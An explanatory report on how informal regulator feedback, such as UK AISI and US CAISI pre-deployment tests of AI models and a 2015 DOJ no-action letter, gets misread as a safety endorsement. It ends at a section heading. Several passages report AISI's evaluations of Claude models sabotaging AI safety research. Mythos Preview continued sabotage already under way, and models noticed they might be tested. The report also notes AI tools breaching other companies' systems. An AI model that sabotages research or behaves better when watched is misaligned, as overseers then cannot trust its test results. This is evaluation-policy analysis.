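# When informal regulator feedback on AI systems is taken as a safety endorsement

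## What is informal regulatory feedback, and how does it differ from certification?

Informal regulatory feedback is any comment, test result or advice that an official body gives a company without making a binding decision on the company's product. Certification is a formal finding, against stated criteria, that a product or organisation meets a standard. Tax offices, securities regulators and labour departments have given informal feedback for decades. More recently, governments have begun giving it to AI developers through AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test and study advanced AI, usually without power to license or block it. The feedback is often useful to the company, but investors, buyers, courts and users who hear about the contact may misinterpret it.

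In a typical case from November 2025, the AI company Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) an early version of its language model Claude Opus 4.5 shortly before releasing it. AISI spent eight days testing mainly whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working as a research assistant inside an AI company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical document that accompanied the model, reports AISI's conclusion that it had found "no instances of research sabotage" across its set of tasks. The card also reports AISI's reservations: the scenarios were few, the model might have noticed that it was being tested, and AISI had looked at no other route to harm. The released version differed somewhat from the one AISI tested, but Anthropic itself expected that the same tests would find no sabotage there either.

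This kind of testing, done before public release with access that the developer grants, is called pre-deployment evaluation. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI would keep its early access to the leading models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

The meaning of "no instances" depends heavily on the method behind it, which *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) later described. A second AI model played the users and supplied the software tools' responses. An automated grader flagged runs that looked like sabotage, and the team read a subset of these and judged them all false alarms. The model under test mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it reasoned before answering. The report also includes a limitation missing from the system card's summary.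 A model disposed to sabotage might act only when highly confident of escaping notice, so the test could miss it.

In a later round, described in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues ran two evaluations on four Claude models. One evaluation tested whether a model would continue sabotage that was already under way. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview did so at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6. This does not contradict the earlier round, because the later one used newer models and different tests. But anyone who had summarized the first result as "the British government found no sabotage in Claude" would have had to qualify that claim.

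### From silence to a licence

The table lists the main ways official bodies respond to companies, in rough order of how far each response commits the body.

| Form | Who gives it | What they examined | Whom it binds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nobody | Possibly nothing | Nobody | Whether anyone looked |
| Oral advice | A member of staff, by phone or in a meeting | The caller's own description | As a rule, nobody | What exactly the caller asked and heard |
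| Staff comments | Staff, by email or letter | The papers the company sent | As a rule, nobody | Whether senior officials agree |
| Test results | A technical body such as AISI | One version of a product, on chosen tasks | Nobody | Other versions, other dangers, whether to release |
| No-action letter | An agency or, often, one of its divisions | The facts the applicant supplied | Usually not even the agency's leaders | Whether those facts are true and the conduct lawful |
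| Advisory opinion | An agency, sometimes by a vote of its heads | A legal question on stated facts | Varies; some protect the requester, or others in the same position | Whether the product is any good |
| Sandbox admission | A regulator that runs a trial scheme | The application and the plan for the trial | Both sides, to the terms of the trial | How the product will fare under the ordinary rules |
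| Certification | An authorised certifier, public or private | The product or organisation, against stated criteria | The certifier to its finding, the holder to the terms of the certificate | Everything outside the criteria |
| Licence | An authority with legal power to refuse | Whatever the statute requires | The authority and the holder | Risks the statute does not cover |

Scrutiny and commitment do not increase together down the table. AISI worked directly with Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days without committing itself to anything, in keeping with the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which ruled out designating any system "safe". A no-action letter is a statement by an agency or its staff that it does not now intend to act against the conduct the applicant has described. It commits the office a little further than a test result does, although the staff who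 write it may never have seen the product. An outsider who hears that "the regulator has looked at it" will probably assume a fair amount of both scrutiny and commitment.

When an authority must approve a product before sale, its silence keeps the product off the market. Silence from an authority that may step in but doesn't have to is weak evidence that it saw no reason to act. AISI's silence does not support even that inference. As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, the institute cannot compel a developer to disclose anything, require changes to a model or stop a release it considers unsafe. Companies can also withdraw its access whenever they like. So when a model goes on sale after an AISI test, a buyer cannot infer whether AISI would have stopped it if it had the power.

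In the middle of the scale, the name given to a piece of advice is a poor guide to its status. Ray (2024), in *Individualized Guidance in the Federal Bureaucracy*, catalogued the advice that US federal agencies give, from telephone calls to formal rulings, and found it under half a dozen labels. The advice also differs in who may rely on it, meaning who may act on it in a way that would harm them if it were wrong or the agency withdrew it. *Promoting Consistency and Transparency in Individualized Guidance*, Ray's shorter account of the finished study in The Regulatory Review, gives examples. Only the taxpayer who requested a private letter ruling from the Internal Revenue Service may rely on it. Any employer in a similar situation may rely in good faith on an opinion letter from the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division. A no-action letter from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)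 expresses the view of one division and does not protect against later enforcement. All three are official letters, and a reader outside the field could hardly tell them apart by looking at them.

A regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product under supervision and often with some rules relaxed, is hard to classify as either informal feedback or certification. The regulator makes a formal decision, but only to let a trial begin while it is still unknown whether the product is safe.

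A company can choose whether to ask a regulator for advice, but it needs a licence or permit to do what a statute otherwise forbids. Ray leaves permits out of the study of advice for this reason. Recent American practice with AI has blurred that line. In June 2026, OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would at first go only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The executive order behind the government's vetting described participation as voluntary, but for the companies the arrangement came close to a licence. The government was still deciding who could use the model and when, which is different from finding that the model is safe.

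### How a narrow statement becomes an endorsement

Informal feedback passes from an official body to a recipient, normally the company. The outside audience is anyone who learns of the exchange without taking part. Implied endorsement is the audience's belief that official contact means approval, when the official body approved nothing.

People come to mistake informal feedback for a safety endorsement in three steps. An official body makes a narrow statement about one version of a product or one set of facts. The recipient repeats the statement without those limits. The audience then interprets it using what they know of official bodies in general, which for most people is inspections, licences and safety marks.

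Suppose a sales brochure said that the British government tested Claude Opus 4.5 before release and found no sabotage. That would be accurate, apart from the question of which version AISI tested. But a hospital or bank might conclude that the government had examined the product now on sale, had looked for the kinds of failure that matter to them, and would have intervened if it had found one. AISI's statement supports none of these conclusions. Anthropic's system card gives the limits of the testing directly below the findings, but they are on page 113 of a document of more than 150 pages, and people who repeat the findings will shorten them.

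Informal feedback can be mistaken for a safety endorsement without anyone lying. A journalist may cut a paragraph to a clause, or a salesperson may remember only the headline. When a company publishes the favourable part of what an official body said and leaves out the rest, this is called selective disclosure, and it raises questions about the company's motives. In the other cases the shortening is innocent, but it misinforms the audience just as much.

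The second step can happen without a published result. Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and relies on a partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The partnership has been formal since February 2024. To protect sensitive information, the agency gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic does not publish the results. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but Anthropic also presents the partnership as a demonstration of its "commitment to rigorous third-party testing". Readers who want to know how the model did can learn only that the two organizations worked together.

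### Why agencies give advice at all

Official bodies often comment before they reach a decision because statutes and regulations leave so much open. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 people about guidance, the general statements in which US agencies say how they read the law or plan to use their discretion. The interviewees covered eight fields of regulation. About half worked in industry and a quarter in the agencies, and most of the rest came from campaign groups and unions. Parrillo cites estimates that a typical agency's guidance has twenty, forty or even two hundred times as many pages as its regulations. Firms want to know what the agency will do, and officials want them to know because a rule is easier to comply with once it has been explained.

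Advice to a single company serves the same purpose. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal body that recommends improvements in how agencies work. Its *Individualized Guidance* (2024), which draws on Ray's research, found that such advice reduces uncertainty, promotes compliance, makes useful transactions possible and can cost less than other forms of agency action. It may also help the agency and the company avoid a later enforcement case. In Ray's interviews, fairness was a reason both for and against giving advice. Some agencies advise freely because small firms cannot afford expensive lawyers, while others decline because advice favours the companies that think to ask for it.

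The best argument for feedback on a product that could do harm is that the developer learns of faults while it can still fix them. Anthropic says the nuclear partnership works this way, with test results feeding into safety measures that the two sides develop together. The AISI test is a weaker example. It began on 13 November and so ended around the 20th, and by the 24th Anthropic had published its system card and was correcting a figure in it. Unless AISI shared findings during the test, Anthropic had a few days at most to act on them.

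ACUS lists worries alongside the benefits. Agencies without proper procedures may give inconsistent answers, and some people lack equal access to the process. Recipients may also follow advice to the letter, even where the agency never meant to bind them, because departing from it looks risky. On this last point Parrillo has the most to offer. The interviews turned up four conditions under which firms feel strong pressure to follow guidance that is not legally binding:

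- the firm needs the agency's approval for something, such as a permit;
- the agency monitors the firm continuously, so the firm invests in goodwill;
- the firm employs compliance officers, whose careers depend partly on good relations with the regulator;
- an enforcement case would be likely, expensive or ruinous.

Where these conditions are mostly weak, as in the workplace safety regulation of most employers, firms are less likely to follow guidance. Parrillo argues that most of the pressure to follow it comes from the structure of the regulatory schemes rather than from officials' intentions, whereas earlier literature accused agencies of coercing firms in bad faith.

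The study is limited as evidence about AI testing. Parrillo found interviewees through referrals from well-connected insiders, and 58 of the 100 who worked outside the agencies had once worked inside them. A more important limit is that the pressures it describes act on regulated firms. An investor reading about an AISI test isn't worried about being inspected, so if that investor gives the test too much weight, the cause must be something else, most likely ignorance of what the institute can and cannot do. Still, the study's finding that an official statement can have more practical weight than its legal status would suggest, even when no official intends it, applies to AI testing too.

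ACUS recommends that agencies state in each piece of individualized guidance how far the requester, or anyone else, can rely on it. It also recommends that they normally publish guidance that may interest other people, and mark it clearly when they change or withdraw it. An agency that wants to settle a question for good can instead issue a declaratory order, which looks rather like advice but is legally binding.

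These recommendations fit AI testing only in part. They cover written answers about how the law applies to someone's circumstances, such as tax rulings and no-action letters, and ACUS expressly left out oral advice. A report on how a model behaved over eight days of tests doesn't address a legal question, so an AI safety institute will have to adapt the recommendations if it wants to base a policy on reliance on them.

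Parrillo looked separately at guidance that favours industry, such as telling firms that the agency will treat some practice as a low priority for enforcement. The people whom the regulation protects can in principle ask the agency to be stricter in a particular case, but in most cases none of them takes part. Customers are similarly absent from pre-deployment evaluation. The institute and the developer decide what to test and what to publish, and customers hear about it afterwards, often from the developer. If those customers then check less for themselves because they believe someone else has checked, economists would call it moral hazard, a term that also covers taking less care in the belief that another party will bear the cost.

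## What do governments tell AI developers before a model is released?

Government testers mostly tell a developer how its model performed in their tests, such as how far it got in a hacking exercise, whether it gave useful help towards a chemical weapon, and how well its safeguards held. In the United States in 2026, officials also told two developers when their new models could be used and by whom. Neither kind of feedback is a finding that a model is safe. AISI has said so in writing, but its American counterpart's public account of its work contains no such statement.

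### AISI's tests and their stated limits

AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, published its approach to evaluations on 9 February 2024, three months after its launch. It named four areas for testing (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Tests for misuse check whether a model makes chemical, biological or cyber attacks easier. Tests of societal impacts look at how a model affects its users and society at large. Tests of autonomous systems examine what a model can do when it acts online largely by itself, such as copying itself or deceiving people. Tests of safeguards measure how well a model's protections stand up to people trying to break them.

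AISI's simplest method is a bank of questions with automatic marking. It also asks experts to attack the model, which testers call red-teaming, and gives the model long tasks that involve web browsers and other tools. In "human uplift" studies, it compares what people achieve with the model and with an ordinary internet search. AISI cannot test every model, so it chooses those it thinks most likely to be dangerous, based on factors such as the computing power used in training. It keeps the details of its methods secret to stop anyone gaming them, and aims to publish only a selection of results.

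AISI then set limits on what anyone should conclude from its work. Its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety", and, as in the government's 2023 paper, they do not aim to designate any system "safe". It gives feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy". It is "not a regulator" and is "ultimately not responsible for release decisions", which it leaves to the companies whose systems it tests.

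The warranty clause goes further than the other limits, which restrict what AISI looked at or what it decides. In this clause, AISI declines to guarantee even the findings it does make. People can blame a certifier for a wrong finding, but AISI offers developers no such recourse, and a customer who hears about the result from the developer has even less assurance. AISI's reason is that the science is young, with "virtually no established standards of best practice". Yet in the same passage it calls its work "a secondary check" and "a supplementary layer of oversight". Those phrases are accurate, but a reader who learns that a government check exists may well assume that a product can fail it.

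The AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated the main limit in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a later post about its first year of testing. It judged the science "too nascent" for certification, meaning confident assurances that a particular system is safe. It also warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. The 2025 and 2026 reports on Claude include narrower reservations about the number of scenarios and whether the model detected that it was being tested. These are more useful to a specialist, though a purchasing manager probably needs the general disclaimer.

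The same post shows how much the words "AISI tested it" can cover. AISI was piloting three levels of testing:

- a light level of automated tests, which take a few days to run and one to two weeks with checking and reporting;
- a standard level, with manual work and some expert attacks, which takes one to two weeks;
- an elevated level for large jumps in ability or worrying findings, with full red-teaming, which can take several weeks.

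AISI says that testing at the light level gives little confidence that it has revealed the most the model can do. Press releases that mention a government test seldom state the level of testing.

### What the American centre examines

The American body is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

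CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated the older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Specialists from across government take part and give feedback, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

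Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This makes sense for national security work, because a determined attacker may get past the safeguards and officials want to know what the model can do without them. But the results then describe a model that no ordinary customer will use. If that model does badly at designing a cyberattack, the result is reassuring about its abilities but doesn't show whether the safeguards on the commercial version work.

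CAISI has a narrower focus than AISI. On its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre commits to focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Neither that page nor the announcement of the 2026 agreements includes disclaimers like AISI's, such as a warning that the tests are incomplete, a refusal of warranty or a statement of who is responsible for the release.

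CAISI's technical staff take uncertainty seriously. NIST's *New Report* announced a CAISI publication on making benchmark results statistically sounder. Politicians have been less careful. When CAISI found in 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones, NIST published the result with a comment from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". This was a public comparison of products already on the market, not private feedback before a release. Still, when the cabinet member responsible for CAISI treats a set of test results as a verdict on whose AI to trust, it is understandable that buyers would too.

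Outsiders now see less of CAISI's work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for telling the public about testing. In November, an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on the safety of certain systems had stopped. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It still publishes some material, and NIST's list of releases includes draft guidance and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that came out in August. The missing public information seems to be mainly about American models.

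The centre has also moved closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would transfer there. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Either way, outsiders will find it harder to tell a technical result from a political decision about a release, which the events of that summer had already made difficult.

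### The American release decisions of 2026

In the spring, Anthropic warned that its model Mythos was very good at finding flaws in software and that criminals could use this ability. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Most of the order concerns defending government computers. Section 3 deals with new models and works in three stages.

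The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its hacking abilities. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government work together to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

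Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a legal commentary from that June, pointed out that the 30 days run up to a model's release to the trusted partners, and that the order leaves open when anyone else gets it. News reports often described the period as a review before public release. No official approves or rejects anything at any stage. The only formal finding is that a model is covered, meaning it is good enough at hacking to worry about.

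Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power. It applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. To comply, Anthropic took both offline, only days after unveiling them. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. O'Brien reported that Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version of Mythos, stayed offline. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) says both models were restored on 1 July.

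For five days, the more powerful model, Mythos, was available while the supposedly safer Fable was not. Reading the government's decisions as a safety ranking would put the two models in the wrong order. The government more likely treated them differently because Mythos went only to selected defenders, while Fable was meant for a much wider public. The technical case for the ban was also disputed. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford who had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable, told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for it.

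Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol as a limited preview for about 20 customers. It said it was doing so at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Accounts of the government's role differ. O'Brien reported that the administration had approved the customers, while OpenAI wrote that their participation "has been shared with the government", which does not imply approval. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

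On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The executive order does not use the phrase, and none of its three stages includes such a decision.

The administration finished its voluntary framework at the start of August. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, described it as a set of tests that measure the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models. The White House official who announced it did not immediately give details of the measures or say how the government would report the results. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, added that the White House would not reveal who had seen the framework or when companies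 would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it, and in November The Information ran a story titled *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

At some point before October, the US administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AISI before release. It later dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) on 12 October. While the request stood, a model could have lacked an AISI test because of American policy, not because of anything about the model. A buyer who looked for AISI's name in a system card could not have known whether this was why it was missing.

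### Was this licensing in practice?

The administration's formal position is the disclaimer in section 3. In June the White House described its dealings with the companies as collaboration. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service likewise read the order as "stopping short of formal licensing". It noted that if major developers decline to take part, nobody reviews their models, a weakness that a licensing law would not have. But it also suggested that Congress consider the action against Anthropic alongside the order, and how that action might affect other companies' willingness to comply.

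The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and frequent opponent of the administration, argues that a series of steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. On 12 June, the government showed that it could take a leading model off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a request to limit its release, then waited for permission to proceed. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who is sponsoring an AI bill, complained that appointees were deciding access company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

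This argument is weakest on OpenAI's motive. The Center infers from the timing that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, since OpenAI was openly unhappy with the arrangement. But OpenAI also said it was going slowly because it was unsure what its model might do in combination with other tools. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Its main complaint is that the rules are secret and nothing checks how they are used, and the unpublished framework is better evidence for that than OpenAI's behaviour.

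Just Security argued, in the days after the order, that the administration could not have imposed a permit system without some basis in statute, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. It expected the scheme to work through the companies' self-interest, because a partnership with the White House would protect the leading firms from competitors. It likened the order to the use of export controls to shape the world market for semiconductors, but noted that export controls are backed by statutes and penalties, while the order is voluntary. Within days, the Commerce Department had turned to export controls, so the order could truthfully disclaim licensing while the government used a separate power to stop a release.

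The critics are largely right about the position developers were in during June and July 2026. A company that released a powerful model against the government's wishes had good reason to fear losing it, and creating that fear is the main effect of a licence requirement. But two episodes in one summer do not establish a lasting system, and the published order would let a developer decline to take part.

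A buyer learns less from the government's consent to an AI model's release than from a licence for a medicine or an aircraft. The law sets out what a licensing authority must examine, and the authority has to apply those criteria to every applicant. For AI models, the criteria are secret and the administration has published no findings, so even if a company needed the government's consent, its customers can't tell what the government consented to.

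### What a green light on hacking leaves open

Suppose a school system is choosing a model to help teachers mark essays, and its staff read that the government has approved it. The framework tests the model's hacking ability, not whether it marks some pupils' work more harshly than others', invents quotations or gives dangerous advice to a distressed teenager. The order's benchmarks also do not cover chemical and biological weapons. CAISI may test for those separately, but those results are not part of what the order asks the National Security Agency to decide.

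Some evidence suggests that test results do not transfer even between related tasks. AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a poor result in one area is not enough to judge how much the model could help in others. A cybersecurity test is an even weaker guide to how a model performs on unrelated tasks such as marking essays.

A government's agreement to a release may not even mean that the model is bad at hacking. According to press coverage that Just Security cites, the 30 days were meant to let officials find and fix vulnerabilities before the release. If so, the government might agree to a release because banks and power companies have repaired their software, even though the model is just as capable of an attack as it was a month earlier. The agreement would then reflect the country's defences, and a customer could easily mistake it for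 an endorsement of the product.

A buyer can reasonably infer that the developer was willing to deal with the government, and that officials who had some access to the model did not, in the end, try to keep it from the public. This is some evidence that the model does not pose the worst cyber dangers, but weaker evidence that it will not cause accidents. In the days before the framework was completed, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Whether a tool attacks someone without permission depends on its behaviour as well as its skill, and a benchmark of hacking skill does not measure behaviour directly.

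### What a clean test can support

Some official results are much clearer than a reported go-ahead. For example, a tester might run 1,000 trials and see no failures. Even then, the number of trials limits what anyone can conclude, and that limit is easy to calculate.

Let *p* be the model's true failure rate per trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

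After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is therefore 3/1,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, a million uses would produce 3,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but a tester with only these trials to go on cannot rule out 0.3% at the usual standard of confidence. Reporting the result as "no failures found" sounds much more reassuring than reporting it as "no more than about 3,000 failures in a million uses".

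Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a model with a known failure rate would pass without a single failure. The table gives some of the results. Two of its columns match the sizes of real sets of test questions. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520, and the largest set in Kaur's review had 2,100.

| True failure rate | Passes 520 trials | Passes 2,100 trials | Passes 10,000 trials |
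|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

A model that fails once in 100 attempts (top row) will almost certainly fail at least once in a few hundred trials, so a clean result is strong evidence against a problem that common. Kaur argues on these grounds that critics who call safety benchmarks worthless go too far. But a model that fails once in 100,000 attempts (bottom row) will nearly always pass, and that rate could be far too high when the failure is helping with a weapon capable of mass killing.

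Test questions are often not independent, because test writers produce many versions of the same question and a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. Suppose 1,000 questions come from 40 templates with 25 versions each, and answers within a template have a correlation of only 0.1. The standard correction, which is approximate, divides the number of trials by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4. That leaves the equivalent of about 294 independent trials and raises the bound on the failure rate to roughly 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million.

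An expert attacker who tries a hundred approaches, each building on the last, has run only one trial in Kaur's sense, because the attempts depend on one another. One good trial can still provide strong evidence. Kaur gives the example of an attack that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If a dangerous model would fail one question in 1,000 and an acceptable one half as many, a tester might need a fixed list of about 4,400 questions to get the same evidence. These numbers are illustrative. To apply the principle, testers have to know how often their attack works on a model that definitely has the dangerous ability, and Kaur found that developers almost never report this.

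All of these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. The 3/*n* bound applies only to the kinds of request in the test, in the proportions in which they appear there. Suppose a model fails only when someone asks about drug doses for children, and such questions make up one in 10,000 test requests but one in 50 requests at a particular clinic. A run of 1,000 trials would have about a 90% chance of including no such questions and so showing no failures. At the clinic, the model would fail 20,000 times in a million uses, nearly seven times the supposed upper bound of 3,000. Adding questions about children's doses to the test would reveal the problem almost immediately, far sooner than running more trials of the same kind.

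Kaur compared two common sets of harmful test requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found the test requests more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This is partly intentional, because such tests imitate attackers and most users are not attackers. The tests may resemble real attacks quite well, but Kaur could not check this because there was no public collection of them. Still, an ordinary office can learn very little about its own risk from a failure rate measured on these tests. The rate can also overstate that risk, since a model that sometimes complies with a skilled attacker may almost never cause trouble for people who use it to write letters.

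AISI accepts that its automated tests do not mirror real-world use, and uses them to identify where experts should look more closely. It also recommends retesting a model after significant changes, such as connecting it to web search or training it further for a specialist field. Buyers often make changes like these. When a law firm connects a model to its case files and gives it new instructions, no government has tested the resulting system.

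A model can also behave differently in tests than in real use. During AISI's sabotage evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes mentioned that it might be in a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, another 10,000 trials without a failure would make the estimate of its behavior under observation more precise, but would put almost no limit on what its failure rate with customers could be.

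## How did no-action letters come to be read as endorsements?

Governments have tested AI models before release for only a few years, so there is little evidence yet of what happens to the results as they pass from reader to reader. No-action letters have a longer history. In 2015 the US Justice Department wrote one about patents on technologies such as Wi-Fi. So many people took it for an endorsement that the department wrote a second letter in 2020 to say it was not one.

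### The Justice Department and the Wi-Fi patents

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association with more than 400,000 members, writes technical standards, including those for Wi-Fi. Many of these standards depend on patented inventions. Once manufacturers have built their products around a standard, the owner of an essential patent could threaten to have the products banned and demand a very high fee, a practice lawyers call hold-up. To discourage it, the IEEE asks patent owners to promise in advance to license their inventions at "reasonable rates", although an owner may refuse.

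Patent owners and manufacturers disagreed widely about what "reasonable" meant. Motorola at first asked Microsoft for $6 to $8 per Xbox, and a court decided on about 3.5 cents. So the IEEE drafted a stricter policy. Owners who made the promise could ask a court to ban a product only if the manufacturer refused to take part in a lawsuit over the terms or to comply with the result. The draft also recommended, but did not require, basing the fee on the smallest saleable part that used the invention. The choice of base can matter a great deal, because a 1% fee comes to 3 cents on a $3 Wi-Fi chip and $6 on a $600 phone.

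Critics complained that companies wanting lower fees had taken over the drafting of the policy. An agreement among companies to hold down a price can break antitrust law, so in September 2014 the IEEE asked the Justice Department for a business review letter, its version of a no-action letter. Two of the IEEE's boards made their approval of the policy conditional on a favourable reply, so its adoption came to depend on a statement that the department did not plan to sue.

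The acting head of the department's Antitrust Division replied in February 2015 with a 16-page letter (Hesse, 2015). On the first page, Hesse wrote that it was "not the Department's role to assess whether IEEE's policy choices are right" for the organisation. On the last, Hesse wrote that the department had "no present intention to take antitrust enforcement action", that this depended on the accuracy of what the IEEE had told it, and that it might still sue if the policy harmed competition in practice. Hesse also noted that the limits on court bans went further than the US government's own recent guidance, which an endorsement would be unlikely to mention.

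In between, however, Hesse explained at length, and mostly in favourable terms, why the policy was unlikely to do harm. The policy had "the potential to benefit competition and consumers", its provisions were "not out of step with the direction of current U.S. law", and its potential benefits probably outweighed any harms. This would look like praise to most readers, but an antitrust lawyer would recognise it as the usual way of deciding whether to sue, which is to weigh a practice's benefits to competition against its harms.

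By mid-April, ten weeks later, Hesse was publicly asking people not to "overread" the letter. According to the trade news service MLex, Hesse said the department had answered the question put to it and had gone to "great pains" to make clear that the answer was not an endorsement.

 

The warning had little effect. The next day a law firm published an article with "DOJ's Endorsement of IEEE Patent Policy" in its title. Delrahim (2020), a later head of the division, included the article among the examples in his letter trying to correct the record. An Indian newspaper wrote in 2016 that the department had endorsed the policy. Two lawyers wrote in 2018 that the department had "endorsed" the principle that courts should rarely ban products over such patents, and a trade group for app developers cited the original letter similarly in a 2019 court brief. Opponents of the policy also read it as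 an endorsement. One urged the department in 2017 to renounce the parts that "endorse certain policies".

The IEEE itself repeated this reading. In May 2016 it published a paper in Mandarin that, by Delrahim's account, argued that the letter confirmed the department's conclusion that the changes benefit competition and consumers. Hesse had written only that they had the potential to do so. *The DOJ 2020 Business Review Letter to IEEE* (Kallay, 2020) reports that an IEEE delegation also presented the policy, and "its relationship with antitrust", to a Chinese government agency in Beijing that month.

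In January 2017 South Korea's competition authority penalised the chip company Qualcomm over its patent practices, and claimed in its decision that the Justice Department had expressed support for the IEEE's limits on court bans. This is the most serious example, because a government used the letter against a company that had not asked for it. But Qualcomm might have lost anyway. The reference comes at paragraph 393 of the decision, and Delrahim claimed only that misreadings "may have influenced" enforcement abroad.

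In September 2020 Delrahim wrote to the IEEE that any claim of an endorsement "is wrong, causes confusion, and must stop". He wrote that the department had indicated in 2015 that it did not then intend to challenge the policy, and "nothing more". His account understates what Hesse had written about the policy's benefits. Delrahim asked the IEEE to ensure that neither it nor its members called the 2015 letter an endorsement, but he set no penalty for doing so.

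Delrahim's evidence of harm is mostly about the policy. Between January 2016 and June 2019, patent owners declined to make the IEEE's promise in 77% of their letters about Wi-Fi. In 2019 the American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards, declined to approve two amendments to the Wi-Fi standard. Patent owners might have reacted the same way if nobody had mistaken the letter for an endorsement. The letter contributed to the harm because the IEEE had made the policy depend on it, but it would have done so even if everyone had read it correctly.

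The misreading probably did more damage in private negotiations. The law firm White & Case wrote in a 2021 commentary, *DOJ Antitrust Division quietly walks back prior administration-era support*, that many companies relied on the 2015 letter as an endorsement when they negotiated patent licences. A manufacturer could tell a patent owner that the US government favoured its position, and the owner might settle for less. The firm doesn't estimate the sums involved. Its commentary also introduces the letter as "approving a standard-setting policy", so even lawyers writing about the misreading repeated it.

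### Was the correction a change of policy?

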